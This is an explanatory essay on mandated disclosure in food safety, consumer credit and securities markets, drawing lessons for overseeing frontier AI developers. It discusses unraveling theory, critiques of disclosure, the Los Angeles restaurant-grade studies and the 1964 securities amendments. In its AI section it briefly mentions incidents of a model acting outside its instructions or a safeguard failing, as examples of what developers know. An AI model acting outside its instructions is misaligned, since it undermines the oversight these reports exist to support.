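# Mandated disclosure in finance, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and its lessons for overseeing frontier AI developers

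## What is mandated disclosure, and how is it meant to change what companies do?

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on a company to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another party. Governments mostly use it where a company knows more about a risk than the people who bear it. In the United States, companies that sell shares to the public must publish their accounts, and operators of nuclear reactors must describe their plants and report mishaps to a licensing agency. Drug companies must enter clinical trials in a public registry, and banks must show their records to examiners, who keep the findings secret. Since 2025, legislators have begun to place similar duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

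Mandated disclosure in US federal law dates back to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which followed exposés of the meat-packing and patent-medicine trades, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research. The fullest general study of the practice, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), compares eighteen disclosure policies. Fung, Graham and Weil counted 133 such policies that the federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005, according to a review of the book in The American Prospect.

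A disclosure rule requires companies to report information but, unlike a safety standard, doesn't prescribe what to do about it. A safety standard might make a factory fit shields to its machines, whereas a disclosure rule might make the employer tell workers which hazardous chemicals they handle and let workers and managers decide how to respond. Legislators must still specify the rule's purpose, who must report, what they must report, in what form and how often, and what happens to those who do not comply. These choices determine what people learn. For example, under the Toxics Release Inventory, a US register of factory pollution that dates from 1986, companies report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release in a year, but they need not explain how poisonous the chemical is or who is likely to breathe it. Early versions of the rule also left out power plants and mines, which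 release large amounts.

### Publication, permission and supervision

The simplest form of mandated disclosure is publication to everyone. Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, must post their hygiene grade, an A, B or C, at the entrance. Customers who see a poor grade can eat somewhere else, and losing them puts pressure on the restaurant to clean its kitchen.

In other cases a company must submit information to an agency to get permission to act. A builder planning a house, for example, sends drawings and structural calculations to the city's building department and may not start work until the department approves them. Few members of the public will look at the drawings, but the builder supplies them because the department will not issue a permit if the file is incomplete.

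A company may also report in confidence to a standing supervisor, as it does when it files a tax return. Each year a business reports its income to a revenue agency, which keeps the return from customers and competitors, can ask for more information and can send an auditor. No single approval ends this supervision. Early factory safety laws worked somewhat like this. Employers had to record and disclose injury rates, but Fung and colleagues point out that the disclosures were meant for the government, not for workers. Federal rules did not give workers information about chemical hazards until 1983.

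Some scholars define disclosure more narrowly. Fung and colleagues reserve the term "targeted transparency" for standardised, comparable information that goes to a broad audience, which covers little beyond publication. Dranove and Jin treat licensing as an alternative to disclosure, because a licence controls who may enter a market while disclosure leaves that to buyers. In the debate over AI, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues separate disclosure from registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, though they also find these categories malleable. A strong argument for the wider definition is that an agency that grants permission, like a supervisor, can judge only what it knows, and most of that comes from the company.

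### From a report to a change of conduct

Every form of mandated disclosure relies on the same chain of events. A trigger, such as a calendar date, an accident or a plan to build, makes a report due. The company reports truthfully. The report reaches a recipient who understands it and can act on it. The company then changes its conduct because the recipient has acted or because the company expects the recipient to act.

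This is a slightly extended version of what Fung and colleagues call the "action cycle". Their version describes public disclosure, in which investors, shoppers or residents use the new information to choose differently, and the company notices and adjusts its products or practices. When the information goes to an official who can refuse a permit or issue an order, the last steps are more direct, because they do not depend on thousands of shoppers changing their habits. The earlier steps are no easier, since a false report misleads an official just as a false label misleads a shopper.

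The chain from disclosure to changed company behavior holds only if every link does. If, for illustration, there were six links and each held four times in five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about one time in four.

Disclosure can fail at any step. The pollution register let companies choose how to estimate their releases, and a change of method sometimes produced a sudden fall in reported pollution without a matching fall in actual pollution. Diners use a grade in the window more readily than the same facts in an online database, because they can see it without searching when they choose where to eat. Chemical safety data sheets do reach workers, but one study that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents, and many of those who did understand could neither change jobs easily nor persuade a manager to switch chemicals.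 Critics of mandated disclosure think recipients are normally this limited in their ability to understand or act on what they are told.

Even when recipients act, the result may not be the one legislators wanted. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. Companies can also respond perversely. Dranove and Jin describe how report cards on hospital death rates may encourage hospitals to improve their scores by avoiding the sickest patients. Mary Graham, who helped devise the action cycle, notes in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that companies may lack the capacity or the interest to lower a risk even after customers have begun to leave.

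### Why a company might volunteer the truth, and why it often does not

Economists have argued that disclosure mandates are unnecessary because a company with a safe product already has reason to advertise its safety. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) illustrates the argument with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer should assume the box is empty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reached the same conclusion, that buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

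Economists call the process "unraveling". For example, five firms each sell a product that would be worth $100 to a buyer if it were harmless. The expected harm to the buyer is $10 for firm A, $20 for B, $30 for C, $40 for D and $50 for E. Buyers know that these five levels exist but cannot tell which firm has which. Each firm knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. A buyer pays $100 minus the expected harm. If a firm stays silent about its level, the buyer uses the average expected harm of all the firms that are still silent.

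| Round | Silent firms | Price a silent firm gets | Firm that now discloses | Its price after disclosing | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | $70 | A | $90 | $20 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | $65 | B | $80 | $15 |
| 3 | C, D, E | $60 | C | $70 | $10 |
| 4 | D, E | $55 | D | $60 | $5 |
| 5 | E | $50 | none | – | $0 |

Firm D shows the mechanism best. At first it stays silent, because silence brings $70 and disclosure only $60. But the silent group looks worse after A leaves it, and worse again after B does. By round 4 silence brings D just $55, so it discloses too. E has nothing to gain from disclosing, but by then buyers know that the only silent firm must be the riskiest. Every firm's risk is therefore public without any compulsion. Grossman showed that a monopolist will also disclose everything if its buyers are sceptical enough.

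In practice, companies voluntarily disclose much less than this argument predicts. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have generally not shown diners their hygiene reports until the law made them, and while highly ranked hospitals advertise their rankings, average ones do not. The argument holds only under demanding conditions, and each can be removed from the example to see what changes.

Suppose it costs each firm $12 to measure and prove its risk. A still gains by disclosing ($20 less $12), and so does B ($15 less $12). C would gain only $10, so it stays silent, and the process stops with C, D and E all selling at $60. Silence is now only a mildly bad sign, since the silent firms include a middling one as well as the worst. This alone doesn't justify a mandate. If a law forced these three firms to report, they would spend $36 in total, and buyers would pay $70, $60 and $50 instead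 of $60 each, which is still $180. The economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that a mandate is excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. A mandate is worth its cost only if the information has a real effect, such as letting cautious buyers avoid firm E or leading E to make a safer product once everyone can see its risk.

Disclosure works less well when a false report carries no penalty and nobody can check it. All five firms will then claim an expected harm of $10, buyers will learn nothing from the claims, and every firm will get $70. If A's safer product costs $75 to make, A leaves the market, and the average risk of the remaining products rises. This is the "lemons problem", in which bad products drive out good ones. Grossman confined the argument to statements that an outsider can verify, such as the weight of a diamond, which excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer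 specialist in the world. Where quality is hard to verify, Grossman argued, a warranty against some visible failure can replace a statement, as when a carmaker guarantees against breakdown. But a guarantee is worth no more than the seller can pay, so it is a poor substitute where the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A duty to report does not solve the problem either, unless somebody checks the reports or punishes false ones when they come to light.

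The argument also depends on recipients thinking less of firms that stay silent. If buyers instead keep offering silent firms the original $70, A and B disclose, C has no reason to, and D and E profit by staying silent, so whoever buys from E overpays by $20.

People do seem to reason this way, at least in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they judged this correctly. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told. This matters for safety disclosure, because somebody who buys lunch every day may learn what an unposted grade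 means, but somebody who lives near a chemical plant may get no feedback until there is an accident. Professional investors or inspectors may well be harder to fool than volunteers in a laboratory game. A permission system does not depend on this scepticism arising by itself, since the agency can refuse an application because it has gaps.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell what the company itself knows. A silent firm may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unraveling fails under this added doubt, because a firm with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. A mandate can even make matters worse. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company required to publish everything it learns about side effects may choose to study them less. A duty to disclose findings may therefore need to be paired with a duty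 to look for them.

The five-firm example also assumes that the people at risk are the company's customers. A factory's neighbours usually buy nothing from it, so even if they correctly infer the danger from its silence, it loses no sales by keeping quiet. For risks to the public, this is probably the most serious gap in the case for leaving disclosure to the market, and it is a reason to send reports to someone with legal power over the company.

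### What AI developers know and outsiders do not

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are in much the same position as that factory. A developer knows how its models scored on tests for dangerous abilities, including results it never published. It also knows about incidents inside the company, such as a model acting outside its instructions or a safeguard failing, and how its staff use unreleased models. Outsiders can experiment with a released model but cannot examine one that exists only inside the company. When a developer is silent about a risk, they often cannot tell whether a test went badly or was never run. Some of the people a failure would hurt will never have been customers. In July 2023, as Graham recounts, seven leading companies promised the Biden administration that they would be more open about security testing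 and about their systems' capabilities and limits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made some of this openness a legal duty. Guha and colleagues are wary of heavy AI regulation but recommend that policymakers concentrate on gaps in information about emerging risks, for instance through the reporting of adverse events. They also warn that a disclosure rule may require information that nobody yet knows how to collect.

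## Why do critics say mandated disclosure usually fails, and are they right?

The most sweeping attack on mandated disclosure comes from two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who made their case in a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and extended it in a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They think disclosure laws fail so regularly, and for reasons so hard to fix, that legislators should give them up without waiting for a substitute. They point out that doctors were right to stop bleeding patients even though they had nothing better to offer for most illnesses.

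### Why the critics expect failure

In Ben-Shahar and Schneider's typical case, a novice must make a complicated decision while dealing with a specialist, such as a first-time buyer choosing a home loan with a mortgage broker. The law requires the specialist to provide information so that the novice can weigh the options and choose well. The book's main examples are consumer credit, consent to medical treatment and privacy policies.

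Critics start by arguing that legislators turn to disclosure after a scandal or financial crisis because they need to do something and a disclosure rule looks almost free. It appeals both to people who distrust regulation and to people who want more of it, and companies prefer it to stricter rules. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, an essay on the book, Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that such laws sometimes pass unanimously.

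Companies must then turn a general duty into a document. The facts are often complex, which makes it hard for lawmakers to write clear instructions and for companies to follow them. A company can therefore do what the law asks and still produce a form that few customers understand. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, law professor Ryan Bubb (2015) recounts one of its examples. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 and simplified it in 1980 because borrowers found the forms obscure. After the financial crisis of 2008, reformers raised the same basic complaints.

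Customers skip most of the disclosures they receive. The judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, admitted to signing the papers for a home loan without reading them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider skipping disclosures sensible, because most people dislike making decisions and have other things to do. In one study in the book, half of the patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. People who do read disclosures often misunderstand them. In another study, only 16 percent of people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, knew enough to choose between its traditional plan and a managed-care plan. When researchers showed 200 patients real food labels, only 22 percent could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread.

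Critics argue that mandated disclosure depends on many steps and fails if any one of them does. Richard Craswell, a law professor who once worked for the US consumer-protection agency, counts nine in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013). Legislators must identify a real problem, correctly choose disclosure as the remedy, pick the right information and enforce the rule. The company must understand what to report and how. The recipient must find the information, understand it, remember it and draw the right conclusion from it.

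Critics argue that better drafting would not fix mandated disclosure, because disclosure duties accumulate. After the financial crisis, a new federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, designed a clearer mortgage form that did well in trials. But Ben-Shahar (2014), in a summary of *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that a borrower at a real closing gets at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages in total. The bureau controls only one of them. Ben-Shahar compares public attention to a common pasture. Each lawmaker who adds a disclosure uses up a little of that attention and makes every other disclosure less likely to be read, but nobody is responsible for protecting the public's attention as a whole.

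### What happens when people can read, and when they do

Economists' standard answer to the complaint that nobody reads disclosures is that a minority of careful shoppers may be enough to stop sellers from offering bad terms. In a competitive market, a seller who wants their business has to improve the terms for everyone, so a disclosure could work even if most people ignore it.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how large that minority is. They tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. Opening it took a click, so access was not the obstacle. If a company with 10,000 shoppers made its licence harsher, ten or twenty of them would open it and few of those would reach the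 relevant clause, which is probably too few to discipline the company.

The study is weaker evidence against disclosure laws than it first appears, because companies write software licences largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. One contributor to a debate on the book in The Regulatory Review objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider lump this private fine print together with information that a government has chosen and standardised. The objection is fair, but probably few more people would read a mandated notice that was just as long and difficult.

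Reading a disclosure does not guarantee that it helps. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers with a conflict of interest, such as a broker who earns more if the client buys. In their experiment, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then gave an estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimators knew it. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only half of these groups carried a prominent notice of that fact. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives the full results in a doctoral dissertation with the same title:

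| | Adviser gains from accuracy, disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

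Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators moved further from the advice after the warning, but not far enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly the true value only because students tended to underestimate jars of coins and the inflated advice pulled their guesses up, and individual guesses were further off. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the changes in earnings fell just short of significance.

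Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A second experiment, with 261 people, addressed the problem of underestimation using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

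The participants were anonymous. Each adviser in the second experiment kept the same partner for four rounds, so a reputation could form to some extent, but none had a career or a professional licence at stake. Cain and Banker (2020) write in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that later experiments disagree about whether disclosing a conflict helps, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they add that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real doctors and brokers are often biased without knowing it, so a patient or client has much less evidence of the bias.

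### What would count as success?

Craswell agrees with "roughly 85%" of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, and thinks that governments use disclosure too often and design it badly. But Craswell argues that they never define success, and so cannot show that disclosure usually fails. They did not draw a random sample of disclosure laws, and they left out some successes. Craswell also finds no study among their sources that weighed the total costs of a disclosure against its benefits and found a net loss.

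The nine-step argument also assumes that each step either happens or doesn't, but a step usually works for some people. If 22 percent of shoppers can use a label, the law may have helped those shoppers. Whether that is enough depends on what the information is worth and what it displaces. Craswell describes an experiment with an advertisement in which UPS truthfully claimed to be cheaper than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 a.m. Of the people who saw it, 37 percent wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. Adding a clarifying line cut that share to 29 percent, but also cut the share who correctly understood the morning price from 47 to 33 percent. This looks like a failure for a trivial price difference, but a notice that corrected 8 percent of patients' mistaken beliefs about a fatal side effect would be a success even if it confused many more patients about something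 minor.

Craswell distinguishes "static" disclosures, which help buyers choose among existing products, from "dynamic" ones, which give sellers a reason to improve them. Let *s* be a product's true safety and *r* the buyer's estimate of it. A static disclosure succeeds if it moves *r* closer to *s*, and a dynamic disclosure succeeds if it moves ∂*r*/∂*s*, the change in the estimate for each unit of change in true safety, closer to 1. Suppose buyers think every car is ten points safer than it is, so that *r* = *s* + 10. A manufacturer that adds five points of safety still gets credit for all five. If buyers noticed only half of each improvement, the manufacturer would have too little reason to improve its cars, even if buyers were right about the ones now on sale.

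Surveys of what shoppers understand therefore cannot show whether a disclosure improved the product. Between the early 1950s and the mid-1960s, information about the tar and nicotine in each cigarette brand became available, disappeared, returned and disappeared again. Few smokers could have said what "tar" consisted of, but tar and nicotine levels typically fell while smokers could compare brands and stopped falling when they could not. Taxes and growing fear of cancer can hardly explain this pattern unless they also reversed every few years. Some of the disclosure was voluntary, though, and low-tar cigarettes are still dangerous.

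Salad dressing labels are a closer test of a mandate. Before a 1990 labelling law, makers of low-fat dressing generally published its fat content and makers of high-fat dressing did not. The economist Alan Mathios found that high-fat dressings were already losing market share, and lost it much faster once labels became compulsory in 1994. If buyers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, as the theory of unraveling predicts, they would have learned little from the new labels.

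Bubb raises a different objection, which is that disclosure can also work through habit and emotion, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge it by whether it supports careful decisions. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, the average purchase had 6 percent fewer calories, although customers' knowledge of calorie content did not measurably improve. One study estimated that graphic warnings on cigarette packets in Canada cut the share of people who smoke by 12 to 20 percent. Bubb doesn't think such warnings correct mistaken beliefs. In survey data that Bubb analysed, only 41.5 percent of American smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking, so a frightening picture would make most smokers' beliefs less accurate. In Bubb's view, the warnings steer people's behaviour, which requires the government to know what people should do. Where the government does know, Bubb adds, a ban or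 a product standard will often work better.

### Did restaurant grades make anyone healthier?

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows became the standard example of a disclosure law that works. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and the county's grading rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors already visited every restaurant, so the main change was that diners could see the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more revenue than those with a B, whereas before the rule scores had made no difference to revenue. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

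The hospital figure was the strongest evidence, because inspectors might simply have graded more generously once grades affected sales. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and Fung and colleagues made it their model of good disclosure. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider at one point accepted it as a success.

Jin and Leslie's method starts from a comparison of changes:

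effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that affected the whole state equally. Jin and Leslie also compared food-borne illness with other digestive disorders to remove the effects of anything that affected Los Angeles hospitals in general. The method fails if something other than grading changed food-borne illness in Los Angeles but not in the rest of the state.

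*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994, and the original data began in 1995, so part of the fall in admissions was the end of the outbreak. If an outbreak raised southern admissions from 100 to 125, for example, the return to 100 would by itself look like a 20 percent improvement over the rest of the state. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found almost the same "effect" there. The original model also assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend over time outside Los Angeles,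 which they did not. When Ho and colleagues corrected this, the effect disappeared.

In a reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They accept that it did not fall significantly relative to the rest of the south, and suggest that grading may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern, and records show that there was one. The 20 percent figure should no longer count as evidence for disclosure, though grades may still have affected health. A few outbreaks cause most of these hospital admissions, and in a working paper Ho and colleagues report that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect.

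Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and other evidence suggests that diners do react to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting scores online reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent and made those restaurants less likely to earn a second alert. But grades are useful only if they reliably distinguish cleaner restaurants from dirtier ones. An earlier study by Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a New York restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its score the next year.

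### Companies that react to being measured

A company may change its conduct even if its customers do nothing. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review debate gives examples. Medicare published ratings of kidney dialysis centres, and death rates later fell at centres with poor ratings, although the ratings did not affect overall patient numbers. When water utilities had to disclose contaminants, large ones cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent, even though households can rarely switch suppliers. Managers may have feared embarrassment, or they may have learned of a problem through the required measurements and could no longer claim ignorance.

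The Toxics Release Inventory, the US register of factory pollution, may have worked the same way. Before the first reports under the 1986 law came out, some large companies promised to cut their pollution by as much as 90 percent, the same contributor writes. The public had not yet seen the figures, so the companies must have been reacting to something else, perhaps their own totals or the publicity they expected.

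The companies' promises are weak evidence that the register reduced pollution. Companies can promise cuts without making them, and those that promised may have been the ones that could cut most cheaply or had already planned to. Later falls in reported releases are not conclusive either, because some came only from new estimating methods and because Congress tightened direct controls on toxic air pollution in 1990. A good test would compare measured pollution at plants that had to report with pollution at similar plants that did not. The promises do suggest that a duty to publish can get the attention of senior managers.

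### Which version of the critique survives

Lauren Willis, a consumer law specialist and critic of the book, accepts that disclosure fails in most consumer settings, but blames the absence of other rules. In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), she calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". In one of the book's cases, a car dealer takes a customer's old car in exchange and hands over the keys to a new one before the loan is final. The dealer can later demand a more expensive loan from the customer, who no longer has the old car to go back to. A clearer form would not prevent this, so Willis would change the law that permits it. If she is right, the main harm of a weak disclosure rule is that legislators believe they have dealt with the problem.

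The critique is therefore strong for untrained people who face a complicated choice once or a few times in their lives, such as taking out a mortgage or consenting to surgery. They have little time, little practice and usually no way to bargain. Longer forms will not help them much, and shorter ones still add to everything else they have to read. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that disclosure nearly always fails. Simple, comparable ratings have sometimes changed what people buy or what companies make, though the Los Angeles case shows how easily researchers can overestimate the benefit.

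The critique has much less bearing on trained officials who receive information as part of their job. Ben-Shahar and Schneider drew their evidence mostly from consumers, borrowers and patients. One contributor to the debate points out that tax returns are mandated disclosures too, and governments could hardly raise revenue without them. A bank examiner reads bank records for a living, can demand a missing document and can order the bank to act. For such a recipient, the last four of Craswell's nine steps depend largely on hiring and training.

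The other five steps remain. Legislators can still ask for the wrong facts, and a company can still meet the letter of the law by handing an agency a thick file. Officials also have limited attention, and an agency that oversees AI developers may not have enough staff who can judge a technical report. Expertise alone would not have been enough for the estimators in the coin experiment. They knew about the conflict of interest, but they had only a glimpse of the jar and no power over the adviser's pay. An official is in much the same position if they see only what a company chooses to show and cannot penalise it for misleading answers.

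## Did securities disclosure improve markets and company behaviour?

People who buy company shares are better placed to use disclosures than borrowers or patients are. Many read company reports for a living, and an investor who dislikes a report can usually sell within minutes. US law has required such reports since the 1930s, but economists still disagree about how large their effects are.

### How the US system works

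After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed two securities laws. The first, the Securities Act of 1933, requires a company to file a registration statement describing its business, finances, managers and risks before it sells shares or bonds to the public. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces both laws, may ask for more detail, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. A company with no revenue and poor prospects may therefore sell shares if it discloses both facts.

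The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies once the shares are trading. It requires a series of further reports:

| Document | When it is due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | 60 to 90 days after the year ends, depending on the company's size | Audited accounts, the state of the business, its main risks |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Accounts that an auditor has reviewed but not fully audited |
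| Current report (Form 8-K) | Often four business days after a listed event | For example, a major contract, a change of auditor or a director's departure |
| Proxy statement | Before a shareholder vote | Directors' qualifications, executive pay, deals between the company and its officers |

Companies file these reports electronically, and the public can read them immediately, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024). Many of the duties depend on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

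Auditors, executives, regulators and investors all have either a duty or a reason to catch false reports. An independent accounting firm audits the annual accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. The SEC can investigate, seek fines and ask a court to bar someone from running a listed company. Investors can also sue. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, the company is liable to buyers even if nobody meant to deceive them. In most suits under the 1934 Act, investors must prove that the deception was deliberate or reckless. But since *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, they usually do not have to show that they read the false statement. Courts presume that the market price reflected the statement, which therefore misled anyone who relied on the price.

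Disclosure can benefit people who never open a filing. Suppose a report reveals a lawsuit that will cost a company $2 a share. Analysts and fund managers notice and sell until the price falls from $50 to $48. A teacher who buys the next day pays $48 without having heard of the lawsuit. This works because a few well-funded investors can trade enough shares to move the price for everyone. The few shoppers who open a software licence cannot protect others this way, because each buys only one copy.

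### Early studies found little benefit

In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), the economist George Stigler compared new shares sold in the 1920s with those sold after the Second World War. If registration had kept bad investments off the market, buyers should have done much better in the later period. Stigler found that new shares lagged behind the market in both periods, and that the improvement was too small and uneven to credit to the SEC. Results varied less after the war, but he thought this was probably because the rules had kept risky young companies out. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied in the same year that Stigler's own figures supported the case for regulation.

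George Benston tested the effects of the 1934 Act in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973). Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange had published their sales figures before the law required it, and others had not. If the law had made companies reveal valuable information, it should have affected share prices more at the companies that had not published their sales. Benston found no meaningful difference between the two groups.

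Both tests could have missed a real benefit. One compared the 1920s with the 1950s, which differed in much more than securities law. Benston's two groups shared the same economy, but both faced the new penalties for lying, so neither shows what would have happened without the Act.

Stigler's test has another weakness, which follows from a model by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Wolfenzon. In the model, investors expect managers to divert some of a company's money to themselves, so they pay less for the shares and still earn a normal return. A law that reduces the diversion raises the share price once, and after that returns are normal again. Stigler looked at returns after purchase, which in this model would be the same with or without an effective law.

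### The 1964 extension

Until 1964, many companies avoided some or all of these duties because dealers traded their shares "over the counter" instead of on an exchange. Congress then extended the rules to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, and later lowered the shareholder threshold to 500. These companies had to register with the SEC, publish regular accounts, issue proxy statements and report share dealings by insiders such as directors.

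Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, used this change as a natural experiment. They collected share prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies, mostly from old copies of the financial newspaper Barron's. In 240 of these, the law was likely to impose all four duties for the first time. Another 738 already registered and published accounts, so they faced only the other two. The comparison group consisted of companies on the New York and American stock exchanges, which had carried all four duties since 1934. For each over-the-counter company and each week, the researchers calculated:

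excess return = the company's return − the average return of exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation

For example, if an over-the-counter company's shares rose by 1.5 percent in a week when those of similar listed companies rose by 1 percent, its excess return was 0.5 percent. As in the study of restaurant grades, the subtraction removes whatever affected both groups. The researchers also adjusted for known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising.

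Their first test examined the weeks in which investors learned that a particular company had complied. Investors could not take compliance for granted, because only about two-thirds of the companies in the two groups complied during the period. The SEC published each filing about 60 days after receiving it, so the test covered the eight weeks before publication as well as the week after (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen, 2006). Over that window, the companies gained about 3.5 percent more than the comparison group. The dates differed from company to company, so a single piece of economic news cannot explain the gain.

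The second test ran from January 1963, when the law was still a proposal, to November 1965, by which time most companies had reached their deadline. Companies that faced all four new duties gained 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than similar listed companies, and also did better than companies that faced only two. During the next 58 weeks, when investors learned almost nothing new about the law, the researchers found no reliable difference between over-the-counter and listed companies. This makes it less likely that the earlier gains came simply from over-the-counter shares doing well in those years.

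The larger figures are less certain than the 3.5 percent. Without adjustments for known patterns in returns, the most affected companies still outperformed the listed ones, but chance could explain the gap. The 3.5 percent result for the compliance weeks does not depend on those adjustments.

Part of shareholders' gain may also have come at the expense of insiders. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and its managers secretly take $1 million of it. If disclosure makes them stop, shareholders receive $10 million instead of $9 million, and the shares rise by about 11 percent. That extra $1 million comes from the managers, so society gains only if the diversion was wasteful, for example if the managers had spent the money on an office that was worth $300,000 to them. Greenstone and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gain was a transfer from insiders. They did find that sales and income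 grew faster at the most affected companies than at listed ones, which suggests that some of the gain was more than a transfer.

The study is good evidence that disclosure made managers serve shareholders better. It doesn't show that managers took more care of workers or neighbours, whose losses affect the share price only if the company has to pay for them.

### Companies that left the market

In 1999, regulators extended the same duties to the small companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system for quoting share prices. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz studied the effects in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005). Many companies left the system rather than comply, and most of them moved to the pink sheets, a less regulated market. The market value of the companies that left fell by 6 to 25 percent.

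Company size probably explains much of the contrast with 1964. The average company in the later study was worth about $9 million, whereas companies that took on all four duties in 1964 were worth an average of $280 million in 2005 dollars. A hypothetical compliance cost of $300,000 a year would be 0.1 percent of the larger company's value but more than 3 percent of the smaller one's. Some of the companies that left may also have had something to hide, and investors could reasonably treat their departure as a bad sign.

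Bushee and Leuz also found that Bulletin Board companies that already filed reports rose in value, and that their shares became easier to trade. The new rule did not change what these companies disclosed, so they seem to have benefited from other companies' disclosures or from those companies leaving the board.

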